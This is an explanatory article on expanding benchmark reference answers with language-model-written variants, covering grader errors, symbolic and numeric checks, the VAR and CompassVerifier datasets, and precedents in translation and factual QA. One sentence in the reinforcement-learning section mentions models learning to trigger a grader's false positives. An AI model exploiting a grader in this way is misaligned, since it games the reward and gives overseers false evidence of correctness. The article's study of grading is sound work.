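# Expanding reference answers with language models: effects on grading in math and science benchmarks

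## Reference answers, automatic graders and false negatives

A reasoning benchmark tests a language model on a fixed set of questions with known answers. For most questions in mathematics and the sciences, the benchmark stores one correct answer, called the reference answer. A grader, which is usually a program and sometimes a second language model, compares each response with the reference answer and accepts or rejects it. The model's score is the share of responses that the grader accepts. This method is cheap and needs no human marker, but the same answer can often be written in several ways. For example, if the reference answer is 1/2, the grader may reject 0.5 and "one half", although all three are the same number. One proposed remedy is to have a language model write other equivalent forms of the reference answer, so that a response can match any of them.

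Suppose the reference answer is √2/2, and four responses end in 1/√2, sin 45°, 0.7071 and 0.7.

| Response | String comparison | Symbolic comparison | Careful human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√2 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| sin 45° | rejects | accepts, if it handles the degree sign | accepts, unless the question was "evaluate sin 45°" |
| 0.7071 | rejects | rejects | depends on the precision the question asked for |
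| 0.7 | rejects | rejects | depends on the precision the question asked for |

A string comparison rejects all four responses because none has the same characters as √2/2. A symbolic comparison converts both answers into mathematical expressions, typically with SymPy, a Python algebra package, and tests whether they are equal. It accepts 1/√2, and it accepts sin 45° unless the parser drops the degree sign and computes the sine of 45 radians, about 0.851. It rejects 0.7071 and 0.7 because the decimal expansion of √2/2 begins 0.70710678 and never ends, so neither is exactly equal to it.

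The human grader has to check what form of answer the question asked for. If it asked for the exact value, 0.7071 and 0.7 are both wrong. If it asked for four decimal places, 0.7071 is right and 0.7 is wrong. If it asked for one decimal place, 0.7 is right. If the question doesn't say, two careful graders could disagree.

*MARIO Eval* (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024) describes a question about cylindrical coordinates whose reference answer contains √2 and 7π/4. The response gave the decimal equivalents, 1.4142135623730951 and 5.497787143782138. Human annotators accepted it, but two older graders rejected it. The paper also gives an example where correctness depends on the question. The roots of x² − 2x − 3 = 0 are 3 and −1, in any order, so (3, −1) is correct even if the benchmark stores (−1, 3). If the question instead asks for the centre of a circle at (−1, 3), the response (3, −1) is wrong. A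 grader that receives only the two strings cannot distinguish these cases.

### Extracting, cleaning and comparing

Most graders extract the final answer from the response, clean it, and compare it with the reference answer. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write this as E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a), where ε extracts the final answer from response r to question q, and ψ cleans that answer and returns 1 if it is equivalent to the reference answer a and 0 otherwise.

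The final answer can be hard to extract because a response may contain pages of working with many intermediate results. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) lists the extraction rules in common evaluation software. One rule takes whatever follows the first "Answer:" and returns nothing if that word is missing. Another, for the GSM8K benchmark of grade-school word problems, looks for a number after four hash marks and otherwise returns "[invalid]". Math-Verify, an open-source grading library from Hugging Face, accepts more formats. According to *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), it tries a series of patterns in order of priority, from an explicit "final answer is" down to a bare number.

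Every such rule fails on some responses. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) collects failures from common training and evaluation frameworks. Many of these frameworks look for a final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box. A grader that takes the first match rejects a response that gives 20 and then corrects it to 25. A grader that takes only one box, whether the first or the last, misgrades answers to a question with two valid values, 5 and 13. The paper would also credit a response that boxes the correct 42 and later boxes 84, which is generous because an examiner would normally hold a candidate to the last answer given.

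Cleaning removes spaces, punctuation, units and formatting commands, leaving only the mathematics to compare. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four graders on reference answers rewritten in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection is the grader's mistake. Adding a full stop to the end of an expression was enough to make a grader reject an answer it had accepted.

Cleaning can also remove too much. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used package for running benchmarks, stripped the box from the reference answer before passing it to Math-Verify, which relies on the box to find the expression. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that the benchmark's own reference solutions scored about 70% when graded this way. The maintainers fixed the bug in August 2025.

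To compare answers, a grader needs a definition of "equal". Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the old grader for the company's public ranking of models made no allowance for rounding, so it judged 1/3 and 0.333333 to be different. A numeric tolerance fixes this but can make a grader accept wrong answers. One grader in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It therefore rejects 1,001 when the answer is 1,000 but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000, which is an error in a counting problem. In the running example, the same tolerance accepts 0.7071, which is off by about one part in 100,000, and rejects 0.7, which is off by 1%, regardless of how the question is worded.

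A grader may also return no verdict because the parser crashes or runs out of time. Xin counts these cases separately from rejections and reports a verdict rate, the share of inputs on which the grader returns any verdict. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) mostly uses a simpler convention for the MATH benchmark of competition problems, marking an answer incorrect if it fails symbolic parsing. The score is the same as if the grader had rejected the answer, but anyone trying to repair the grader can no longer tell what went wrong.

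Together, these grading errors can noticeably change scores. When Hugging Face replaced the old grader and regraded all 3,751 models on its leaderboard, models were credited with an average of 61 more correct answers out of 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because those models usually put their answers in boxes and the old grader could not extract them.

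### Kinds of grader

Exact match accepts a response only if its text equals a stored answer, usually after light cleaning such as lowercasing. Containment match accepts a response if a stored answer appears anywhere in it. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses containment as the most permissive of three scoring rules and tracks the gaps between them, which is an easy way to find out how much of a low score comes from formatting. Containment avoids most extraction failures, but it also passes a response that considers the stored answer, √2/2, then discards it and settles on √3/2.

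Papers don't always use these names consistently. The "normalized exact match" in *RENDER* (2026) lowercases the text, strips punctuation and drops articles, then accepts a response that contains the reference answer or is contained in it, so "John" would pass for "John Smith". *RENDER*'s instructions to its language-model grader list that same response as incorrect.

A rule-based grader, such as Math-Verify, uses rules to extract and clean the answer in a response and compare it numerically and symbolically with the reference answer. A model judge is a language model that decides whether the response and the reference answer agree. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as its judge, with written instructions on which numeric expressions and units of time count as equivalent.

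Some benchmarks avoid the problem by restricting the questions. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, includes only questions whose answers are numbers or objects that SymPy can represent. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that this narrows what a benchmark can test, and uses a language model to grade answers to its own olympiad-level questions.

### The two errors and what they do to a score

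A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses it rejects. A false positive is a wrong response that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses it accepts.

Papers often report the share of rejected responses that were correct, which differs from the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that were rejected. The difference can be large, as in *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark built around textbooks and olympiad problems. Its rule-based grader accepted 739 of 6,720 responses from one model and rejected 5,981. A model judge then reviewed the rejected responses and accepted 1,753. If the judge was right, 29% of the rejections were mistakes. Counting the 739 accepted responses as correct too, there were 2,492 correct responses, of which the rules rejected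 1,753, a false-negative rate of 70%.

Let p be the model's true accuracy. The grader accepts most of the correct responses and a few of the wrong ones, so on average

measured accuracy = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR.

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the grader has an FNR of 0.10 and an FPR of 0.01, the correct responses contribute 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.720 to the measured accuracy and the wrong ones 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002. The total is 0.722, almost eight points too low. These error rates are plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for one rule-based grader. If the error rates are known, the equation can also be solved for the true accuracy p, a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

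Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same relation to work out which way a score is biased. The two errors cancel when p = FPR/(FPR + FNR). Below that point the score is too high, and above it too low. For the grader in the example the crossover is at about 9% accuracy, so it underrates any model better than that, and the gap widens as the model improves:

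| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of rejected responses that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 2% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 9% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 29% |
| 95% | 85.6% | 66% |

The grader is the same in every row. A stronger model gives it more correct responses to reject by mistake and fewer wrong ones to accept by mistake. At 95% true accuracy, two thirds of the responses marked wrong are actually correct, and even a perfect model would score only 90%. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* that errors by a model judge can similarly hide real differences between strong models.

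The table holds the error rates fixed, but in practice they vary between models because some models happen to write answers in the form the grader expects. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained to follow instructions and one not, on the 500-problem benchmark MATH-500, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts passed. The untuned version led by 10.8 points under the standard grader and by 0.8 points under Math-Verify.

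A change in answer format can also look like progress during training. In one comparison in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), the share of responses with a boxed answer rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among the boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. Unboxed answers earned little credit, so most of the rise in the overall score came from the model boxing its answers more often. Nobody regraded the unboxed answers, so it is unknown how many were correct.

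The same graders matter in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to improve a model's reasoning, the model produces many responses and the grader's verdict on each one is the reward. A false negative penalises the model for a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi found across several studies that false positives the model can learn to trigger may stall or ruin training.

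### Rewriting the answer

Language models can rewrite either the question or the reference answer in a benchmark item. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) paraphrases the question to test whether a model still answers consistently when the wording changes. Rewriting the reference answer leaves the question alone and changes which responses the grader will recognise as correct. *CompassVerifier* (2025), for example, used a language model to write one to three alternative forms, or variants, of each reference answer in order to train a model judge on them. Storing the variants beside the reference answer, and accepting a response that matches any of them, gives an expanded answer key. In the running example, the key might hold √2/2, 1/√2 and sin 45°, and someone would still have to decide whether to accept 0.7071.

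Proposals for reducing false negatives change different parts of the grader. One is to keep the comparison simple and give it additional correct answers to match. Another is to keep the single reference answer and improve the code that extracts answers, parses them and tests them for equality. A third is to use a language model as the judge, so that it reads each response during grading and decides whether it is correct.

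## How a language model expands a reference answer

A developer expands an answer key before grading. For each question, the developer identifies the type of answer, prompts a language model for variants that suit that type, removes duplicates, checks the rest, and stores the correct ones.

Most of the detailed descriptions of how language models expand reference answers come from researchers who wanted variants for training or testing a grader. Their methods also work for answer keys, but a wrong variant in a key makes the grader accept wrong responses, while one in a test for graders is useful as long as someone labels it as wrong.

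### Classifying the answer

The type of an answer determines which rewrites are safe. A fraction can become a decimal and a quantity can be converted to another unit, but the coordinates of a point must stay in order.

A language model can do most of the sorting of answers by type. For the test set in *CompassVerifier*, DeepSeek-V3 sorted 2,817 items into seven types: multiple choice, numbers, formulas, short texts, sequences, yes-or-no answers, and answers with several parts. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide answers more finely. They built a test for graders that covers five fields, and wrote 21 prompts for different types of answer. Mathematics has separate prompts for intervals, expressions and equations. Chemistry has nine prompts, including one each for solvents, yields and reaction temperatures.

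Someone still has to check ambiguous answers against the question. For example, (−1, 3) could be a point, a pair of roots, or an open interval.

### Prompting for variants

A typical prompt contains the reference answer, a list of permitted transformations, a worked example, and the number of variants wanted. For mathematical expressions, Zheng and colleagues list factoring, partial fractions and trigonometric identities, among others. For physical quantities, they list scientific notation and unit conversion. The model writes the variants, but a person has to draw up the list and the example for each type of answer.

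Including the question along with the reference answer is safer. Zheng and colleagues include it in their physics prompts, but their mathematics prompts give the model only the answer, so it can't determine whether the question asked for an exact value or a simplified form.

Asking for many forms of a simple answer can also produce incorrect ones. Zheng and colleagues ask for ten forms, and some examples in their prompts are not equivalent to the original answer. For the interval [0, 1], the examples include the five separate numbers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For a reaction temperature of 80 °C, they include "room temperature" and "ice bath", and for a yield of 85%, they include both "quantitative yield" and "trace product". Anyone who reused these prompts to build an answer key would need to check the results strictly.

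### Removing duplicates

Models often write the same answer in different typesetting, and the grader's cleaning code may already merge those versions. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a grader for the MATH benchmark that treats three LaTeX spellings of the fraction 1/2 as one answer but treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different. Adding a second LaTeX spelling to that grader's key changes nothing, but adding 0.5 lets it accept correct responses it would otherwise reject. A program can remove duplicates by running every variant through the grader's cleaning code and keeping one copy of each result.

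Deduplication should not remove variants merely because they are mathematically equal. If it used SymPy to check equality, it would treat 1/√2 and √2/2 as duplicates and remove a form that the answer key should include.

Multiple-choice benchmarks need that stricter test, since two equal options would both be correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined a multiple-choice version of MATH whose developers had used SymPy to remove equal options. All 16 items it flagged still had two options with the same answer, such as 20 and 20%, or the same LaTeX with and without dollar signs. Such duplicates do little harm in an answer key because they only make the list longer.

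### Checking each variant

For a formula, the strongest check is symbolic. The program subtracts the variant from the reference answer and tries to simplify the difference to zero. Zheng and colleagues give this pair as an example of equivalent answers:

(2x − 7)/((x + 1)(x − 2)) and 3/(x + 1) − 1/(x − 2).

Putting the second expression over a common denominator gives the numerator 3(x − 2) − (x + 1) = 2x − 7, so the two expressions are equal.

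Simplification sometimes fails to show that two equal expressions are equal. The program can then substitute numbers for x and compare the results, which Zheng and colleagues recommend in their instructions to model judges. At x = 0 both expressions above equal 3.5, and at x = 3 both equal −0.25. If the variant had a plus sign instead of the minus, it would equal 2.5 at x = 0, which would be enough to reject it.

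Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, although for some expressions it amounts to a proof. Two different polynomials of degree d or less can agree at no more than d points. Multiplying both expressions above by (x + 1)(x − 2) leaves polynomials of degree 1, so agreement at two points proves that they are equal. For functions in general no fixed number of points is enough, and the choice of points matters. Two of the transformations that Zheng and colleagues list show what can go wrong:

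- They simplify (x² − 1)/(x + 1) to x − 1. The two agree everywhere except at x = −1, where the fraction is undefined, and a random test will almost never land on that point.
- They replace sin x with x − x³/6, the start of its Taylor series. At x = 0.1 the two differ by less than one part in a million, so a test with a loose tolerance and small values of x would pass them. At x = 2 they are 0.909 and 0.667.

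An answer without variables has no points to sample, so the program evaluates it once, to many digits. The values of √2/2 and 1/√2 agree to any number of digits, while 0.7071 differs from them at the sixth decimal place.

A program can also check units by converting both quantities to the same unit. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, tested its grader's unit checks. The grader accepted the correct value in an equivalent unit in all 7,334 cases and rejected the reference value in an incompatible unit in all 8,234.

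When a reference answer is a name or phrase, the only available check on a variant is usually another language model. Zheng and colleagues used five models and replaced a variant when several of them agreed that it was clearly wrong. For the final labels of their test set, they instead had at least two people with a degree judge each answer, and a third settled disagreements. This caution was justified, because GPT-5 correctly judged fewer than half of the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics, though the researchers had favoured cases on which models disagreed with each other or with the experts.

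One of their chemistry samples shows why a variant needs more than one kind of check. The question gives a compound's chemical name and asks for its SMILES string, a way of writing a molecule's structure as text. Two of the generated variants are names of the compound, which don't answer the question because it already supplied the name. Another variant is a SMILES string with three nitrogen atoms, where the reference answer has four. Chemistry software could catch that error, but it wouldn't flag the names because they identify the right molecule.

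Mathematical answers have the same problem, because an equivalent form may not be what the question asked for. Under the annotation rules in *CompassVerifier*, an equivalent but unsimplified formula counts as wrong if the question asked for simplification. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier* that 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π are different answers to an exact problem but may both be acceptable in an applied one.

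A benchmark can settle many such cases in advance with a written rule. *Physics* (2025), a set of university-level problems, counts a number as correct if it is within 1% of the reference answer or equals it when rounded to the same number of significant figures. A program can apply the rule, but a person has to choose it and read the questions where it doesn't apply.

### Storing the list

Saving the variants is easy to automate. Recording which check each one passed and who approved it makes bad entries easier to find and remove later. The developer should also finalize the list before grading starts, because adding variants after looking at one model's rejected responses would help that model more than others whose responses nobody had examined.

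### Example: a torque of 6.79 N·m

Zhao and colleagues describe a question that asks for a torque in newton metres. The reference answer is 6.79Nm, and the response gives 6.79 with no unit. Their grader accepts the response because the question specifies the unit. If a response contains several final numbers or a unit the grader does not support, the grader leaves the decision to a language model.

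Suppose a developer wanted to expand this reference answer instead. The prompt might read:

> A question asks for a torque in newton metres. The reference answer is 6.79Nm. Write eight other ways to state this answer correctly. You may respell the unit, leave it out or convert it. Do not round the number. Write one answer per line.

The model might return the eight variants below.

| Variant | Result of the check | Decision |
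|---|---|---|
| 6.79 Nm | Identical to the reference answer after cleaning removes the space | Drop as a duplicate |
| 6.79 N·m | Same value and unit | Keep |
| 6.79 newton metres | Same value and unit | Keep |
| 6.79 | Same value, and the question supplies the unit | Keep |
| 679 N·cm | Converts to 6.79 N·m | Keep if other units are allowed |
| 67.9 N·cm | Converts to 0.679 N·m | Throw out |
| 6.8 N·m | About 0.15% too high | Throw out, since the prompt forbids rounding |
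| 6.79 J | Converts to 6.79 N·m | Throw out, since the joule is not a unit of torque |

A program can reject 67.9 N·cm on its own because the value is ten times too small, but it would probably accept 6.79 J. One joule equals one newton metre, so a unit converter treats the two units as the same. Physicists use joules for energy and newton metres for torque to keep the two quantities apart. A person has to catch this error or write a special rule for it.

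The developer has to decide whether to keep 679 N·cm. Under *CompassVerifier*'s annotation rules, a response in a different unit is correct if its value is right after conversion, but a strict examiner might insist on newton metres because the question named them. If the developer keeps it, the final key contains 6.79Nm, 6.79 N·m, 6.79 newton metres, 6.79, and 679 N·cm.

Adding the bare number 6.79 as a variant of the reference answer 6.79 N·m is safe only if the grader keeps units when it cleans a response. If it strips them, 6.79 kN·m also becomes 6.79, and the grader accepts a torque a thousand times too large.

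The rounded variant shows a limit of the method. Under the 1% rule in *Physics*, 6.8 N·m would be correct, and so would any other value between about 6.72 and 6.86. A list of strings can't include every number in that range, so a benchmark that allows a tolerance has to compare numerical values.

### Three uses of variants

Researchers use variants in answer keys like the one above, to measure the probability a model assigns to an answer, and to train or test graders. All three uses begin with a language model rewriting an answer, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one use for evidence about another.

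The grader compares the tested model's response with the variants in the expanded answer key. A bad variant affects the grade of every response that matches it, for as long as the benchmark is in use.

Probability scoring does not involve a written response. The evaluation software calculates how probable the tested model finds the text of each option in a multiple-choice question, and takes the most probable option as the model's choice. This penalises a correct option if its wording is unusual. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) therefore adds paraphrases of each option and uses the most probable one:

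score(option) = max log P(v | question), taken over all wordings v of that option.

Suppose a question's options are √2/2, which is correct, and √3/2, and the model assigns them log probabilities of −6 and −5. The model's answer is then √3/2, which is wrong. If the variant 1/√2 scores −4, the correct option has the highest score. The developer must write variants of √3/2 too for a fair comparison, because an option with more wordings has more chances of a high score. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities.

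When variants are used to train or test a grader, each one becomes part of a labelled example containing a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. Xin's audit, which rewrote reference answers to see whether graders would still accept them, uses variants this way, as do *SCI-Verifier* and the two datasets described next. A grader learns a false equivalence from an error in a training example, and loses marks for a correct decision when the error is in a test example. The variants are no longer needed after training, and the benchmark keeps its single reference answer.

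### The VAR dataset

Chen and colleagues built the Verify Answer for Reasoning (VAR) dataset to train and test their model judge, xVerify. They collected 191,600 responses from 19 language models to questions from 24 existing datasets, then selected examples for training, test and generalisation sets. The training and test sets use questions from the same 17 datasets. The generalisation set uses questions from the other seven and includes responses from four models that do not appear in the training set.

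GPT-4o labelled every selected response twice, with a different prompt each time. People then labelled all the responses in the test and generalisation sets. In the training set, they labelled only responses to the harder mathematics problems and responses to which GPT-4o had given two different labels.

To add variety, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite mathematical answers with two prompts. In the first, it received a question and its reference answer and had to write three to five equivalent forms of that answer. In the second, it received the sentence stating a response's final answer and had to write three to five versions of that sentence, each with the result in another form. If a rewrite is faithful, the original label of correct or incorrect still applies.

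The first prompt includes two worked examples. In one, the reference answer is 2700, and the variants are 2700.0, "Two thousand seven hundred" and three typeset versions of 2.7 × 10³. In the other, the reference answer is π/2 − 2α, and the variants include "pi/2 - 2alpha" and "0.5 * pi - 2 * alpha". The variants change only the notation and use no factoring or trigonometric identities, so a model that follows the examples closely will do little algebraic rewriting.

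The second prompt leaves out the question, so GPT-4o could turn 2700 into 2.7 × 10³ even if the question asked for a whole number. Both prompts instruct the model to keep the answers equivalent, but Chen and colleagues don't describe a separate check that it did.

They also altered other kinds of example. They renumbered the options in multiple-choice questions, added or removed wrong options, and reworded sentences such as "The answer is B". The sets grew as follows:

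| Set | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 36,941 | 43,204 | 17.0% |
| Test | 5,194 | 6,122 | 17.9% |
| Generalisation | 5,366 | 6,468 | 20.5% |

Most of the growth in all three sets comes from altered multiple-choice examples, so these increases don't measure the number of mathematical variants. The final training set contains 6,264 altered multiple-choice examples, one more than its entire increase of 6,263. In the other two sets, they account for 844 of 928 and 925 of 1,102 added examples. The rewritten mathematical answers may have replaced existing examples instead of adding to them, but the published counts don't show how many there were.

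### CompassVerifier's formula augmentation

*CompassVerifier* handles equivalence more carefully. Its developers were also training a model judge, and they wanted it to recognise correct formulas that look very different from the reference answer.

The first step is to put the reference answer into a canonical form, a single standard way of writing it, with consistent numerical precision and symbolic structure. For example, 2/√8 and 1/√2 might both become √2/2. Every variant then starts from the same expression, whatever notation the dataset used.

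DeepSeek-V3 next writes one to three alternatives. It may rearrange the symbols, for instance by applying an algebraic identity or removing a root from a denominator. It may also write the number as a decimal, or as an equivalent integer or fraction. The instructions forbid any loss of precision. Taken strictly, this allows 0.125 for 1/8 but rules out 0.333 for 1/3 and 0.7071 for √2/2. A fraction in lowest terms has a finite decimal form only if its denominator has no prime factors other than 2 and 5.

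A symbolic algebra program then checks every variant for equivalence, and experts review some for correctness and natural presentation. *CompassVerifier* doesn't report how many variants the experts reviewed or how many variants failed. It includes the prompts for judging responses but not the prompt for writing variants. Another developer could follow the steps but not reproduce the list exactly.

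The process produced 18,118 training examples from 14 scientific and engineering disciplines, about 19% of the 96,832 used to train the judge. It is the more useful of the two processes for someone building an answer key because it includes an automatic check. However, the check covers only equivalence. *CompassVerifier* handles the question's other requirements with separate training examples that teach the judge to reject equivalent answers in the wrong format. An answer key has no such second stage, so the developer must remove variants in the wrong format before storing the list.

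### Benchmarks with model-written answers

A brief search found no mathematics or science benchmark that includes model-written variants in its published answer key. Researchers have added such variants to answer keys in factual question answering, according to the type of entity in the answer, and to the datasets described above for training and testing graders.

The nearest case is *ASAP-SAS*, a collection of students' short answers that came without reference answers. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to write a one-sentence reference answer for each question, for use in automatic scoring. The model received only the question text, so it had to produce the answer itself, which is riskier than rewriting one that someone has already checked.

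*PhysMent* (2026), a physics benchmark, accepts alternative forms of an answer without storing a list of them. Its standard grader allows a small numerical tolerance and otherwise uses containment match. A second round of grading can then accept a rejected response, but only if it fits one of four predefined categories. Under two of these categories, the second round accepted 15 responses that used a different name for the same object, such as "2" for "object_2", and 35 that used a correct formula but had rounding errors beyond the normal tolerance.

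## The case for expanding the answer key

To expand an answer key, the developer makes about one language model call per question before grading starts. After that, the grader only compares text, whereas a model judge has to process every response from every system tested. Supporters of expansion add that anyone can read a published key, that a text comparison gives the same verdict every time, and that the grader can report which entry a response matched.

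Most of the evidence for these claims comes from machine translation and factual question answering, where benchmarks have stored several acceptable answers for more than twenty years.

### Cost, consistency and transparency

The cost argument is older than large language models. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) scored machine translations against professional translations, and pointed out that these references were reusable and incurred "only a one-time startup expense". *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument for references written by a language model. The alternative is to grade with a model judge, and the paper left one such judge out of its follow-up experiments because the underlying model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, cost too much.

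*Return of EM* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports the costs of expanding the answer key and of judging answers for two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Expanding the key for 3,020 Natural Questions items cost $1.93, and judging one system's answers to them cost about $0.50. For 1,938 TriviaQA items, the costs were $1.11 and about $0.32. On both datasets, expanding the key is cheaper when four or more systems are graded.

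These are small sums for a single benchmark. They matter more in reinforcement learning, where a grader may mark millions of responses. At the Natural Questions rate, a million verdicts would cost about $170. The $1.93 excludes human work, since the researchers labelled sample answers and wrote the examples for the prompts. The saving also depends on publishing the expanded key, because if each team generates its own, each has to pay for it and their scores are no longer comparable.

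Publishing the key also makes grading repeatable. Tang and colleagues warn that OpenAI's service can return different variants for the same input, and that the company may withdraw a model. A stored key preserves the output of one run, so neither problem affects later grading, whereas a benchmark that relies on a hosted judge is exposed to both for as long as the benchmark is in use.

Transparency matters most when someone disputes a verdict. If a grader accepts a torque because it matches the entry 679 N·cm, a physicist who objects can delete that entry and regrade every response. A judge's mistakes can be harder to trace. Lee and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their judge disagreed with people, and in 84% of them they found no understandable reason for its verdict. One question asked who had played in the most Masters golf tournaments. The reference answer was Gary Player, the response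 was Jack Nicklaus, and the judge accepted it. (In the other 16%, the human label was wrong.)

### Several references in machine translation

BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, counts how many short word sequences in a translation also appear in the reference translations. It was designed for several references because good translators choose different words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues warned in *BLEU* that extra references raise the score. On about 500 sentences, a human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four. Expanding an answer key also raises scores, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same key.

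More references do not always make a measure more accurate. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to paraphrase existing German references as much as possible. The researchers then compared BLEU's ranking of 22 translation systems with a human ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The original reference gave 0.72 and a single paraphrased one gave 0.79, but four references together gave only 0.75. Most of the matches in the set of four still came from the ordinary references, which shared a style that follows the source sentence closely.

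People wrote those paraphrases. Researchers had been using machine paraphrases since 2006, in systems such as ParaEval, but Freitag and colleagues considered automatic paraphrasing far from perfect and mostly limited to local changes.

By 2023 language models could do better. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten instructions for rewording a reference, such as changing the sentence structure or using less formal language, and took one variant from each. For Chinese-to-English translation, this raised the correlation between BLEU and human ratings of individual sentences from 0.145 to 0.194. Across six measures the average gain was 0.029, compared with at most 0.024 when all ten variants came from the same instruction. Tang and colleagues suggest that using more than about 20 references is unlikely to be worthwhile.

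A second model judged that about 5% of the reference variants had changed the meaning, but removing them made almost no difference. Each translation was scored against whichever reference matched it best, so a poor reference rarely counted. This finding does not carry over to answer keys, where a wrong variant can cause a wrong answer to be marked correct.

### Aliases in question answering

Answers to factual questions are much shorter than translations, and graders usually mark them either right or wrong. TREC, a long-running US evaluation programme, has included question answering since 1999. Different systems seldom return exactly the same text, so the organisers published patterns for each question and accepted any answer that matched one. TREC's *Question Answering Collections* calls this "a partial solution".

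Later datasets took alternative names from reference works. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) accepted any alias that Wikipedia recorded for an answer. This suited their questions, since almost 93% of the answers in a sample of 200 were titles of Wikipedia articles. For numbers and free text, they kept a single answer. Even with the aliases, 3 of the 100 rejected answers they checked were valid.

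In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) extended the idea to other datasets, using aliases from Freebase, a large database of facts. Under exact match, expanded keys raised a system's score by 1.5 points on Natural Questions, 0.7 on SQuAD and 4.8 on TriviaQA, whose expanded key used existing Wikipedia aliases instead. A higher score proves little by itself, because a key that listed every possible string would give every system full marks. Si and colleagues therefore checked 50 answers per dataset that had changed from wrong to right, and 145 of the 150 were correct.

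Aliases can be wrong answers when a question is about the name itself. One SQuAD question asks for Everton football club's semi-official nickname. The correct answer is "the people's club", but Freebase supplies the alias "Everton F. C.".

Aliases also don't help a grader that cannot find the answer in a longer response. In *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) tested this on 8,920 questions about laws and court cases, with aliases from Wikidata. The figures below give the share of attempted questions that each grader marked correct for two models.

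| Grader | SaulLM | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, one answer | 35.6% | 8.1% |
| Exact match, with aliases | 73.2% | 11.1% |
| Containment match, with aliases | 81.2% | 63.0% |

SaulLM, which had extra training on legal text, often gave a bare name, so accepting aliases doubled its score. Mistral-7B tended to surround its answers with other text and gained almost nothing from aliases until the grader searched the whole response for a match. This method, called containment match, can also accept wrong answers. When the correct jurisdiction was the United States, it accepted "the state of Louisiana, United States", and El Hamdani and colleagues had to write extra rules to catch such cases.

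### Expansion by type of answer

*Return of EM* is the most direct test of model-written answer keys. Lee and colleagues first collected several systems' answers to training questions and labelled them by hand to see how correct answers vary. The variation depended on the type of answer. Dates were written in a different order or with a shortened month, durations were given in different units, and people's names included or left out middle names.

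They then used spaCy, an open-source language-processing package, to sort the test answers into 18 types, such as dates, people and places, plus a category for everything else. For each main type, they chose eight training questions and expanded the answers by hand. They gave GPT-3.5 these examples along with the new question and its stored answers, and it wrote the variants. The length of the lists in the examples controlled how many variants it wrote.

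The researchers graded five systems, four of which were language models that tended to answer in sentences. They used containment match and checked its verdicts against existing human ones. For comparison, they also tried keys written from an instruction with no examples, keys written with randomly chosen examples, and GPT-3.5 as a judge. The table gives each method's average agreement with the human verdicts.

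| Grader and key | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, original key | 38.8% | 34.3% |
| Containment match, original key | 84.1% | 86.8% |
| Containment match, Freebase aliases | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| Containment match, Wikipedia aliases | not tested | 91.6% |
| Containment match, bare instruction | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Containment match, random examples | 85.3% | 89.5% |
| Containment match, type-specific examples | 87.9% | 92.8% |
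| Model judge | 88.1% | 95.3% |

On Natural Questions, careful expansion came within 0.2 points of the judge, while expansion from a bare instruction did worse than no expansion. On TriviaQA, every kind of expansion helped, but the judge still led by 2.5 points. Wikipedia aliases, which need no language model, did almost as well on this dataset as the best model-written key.

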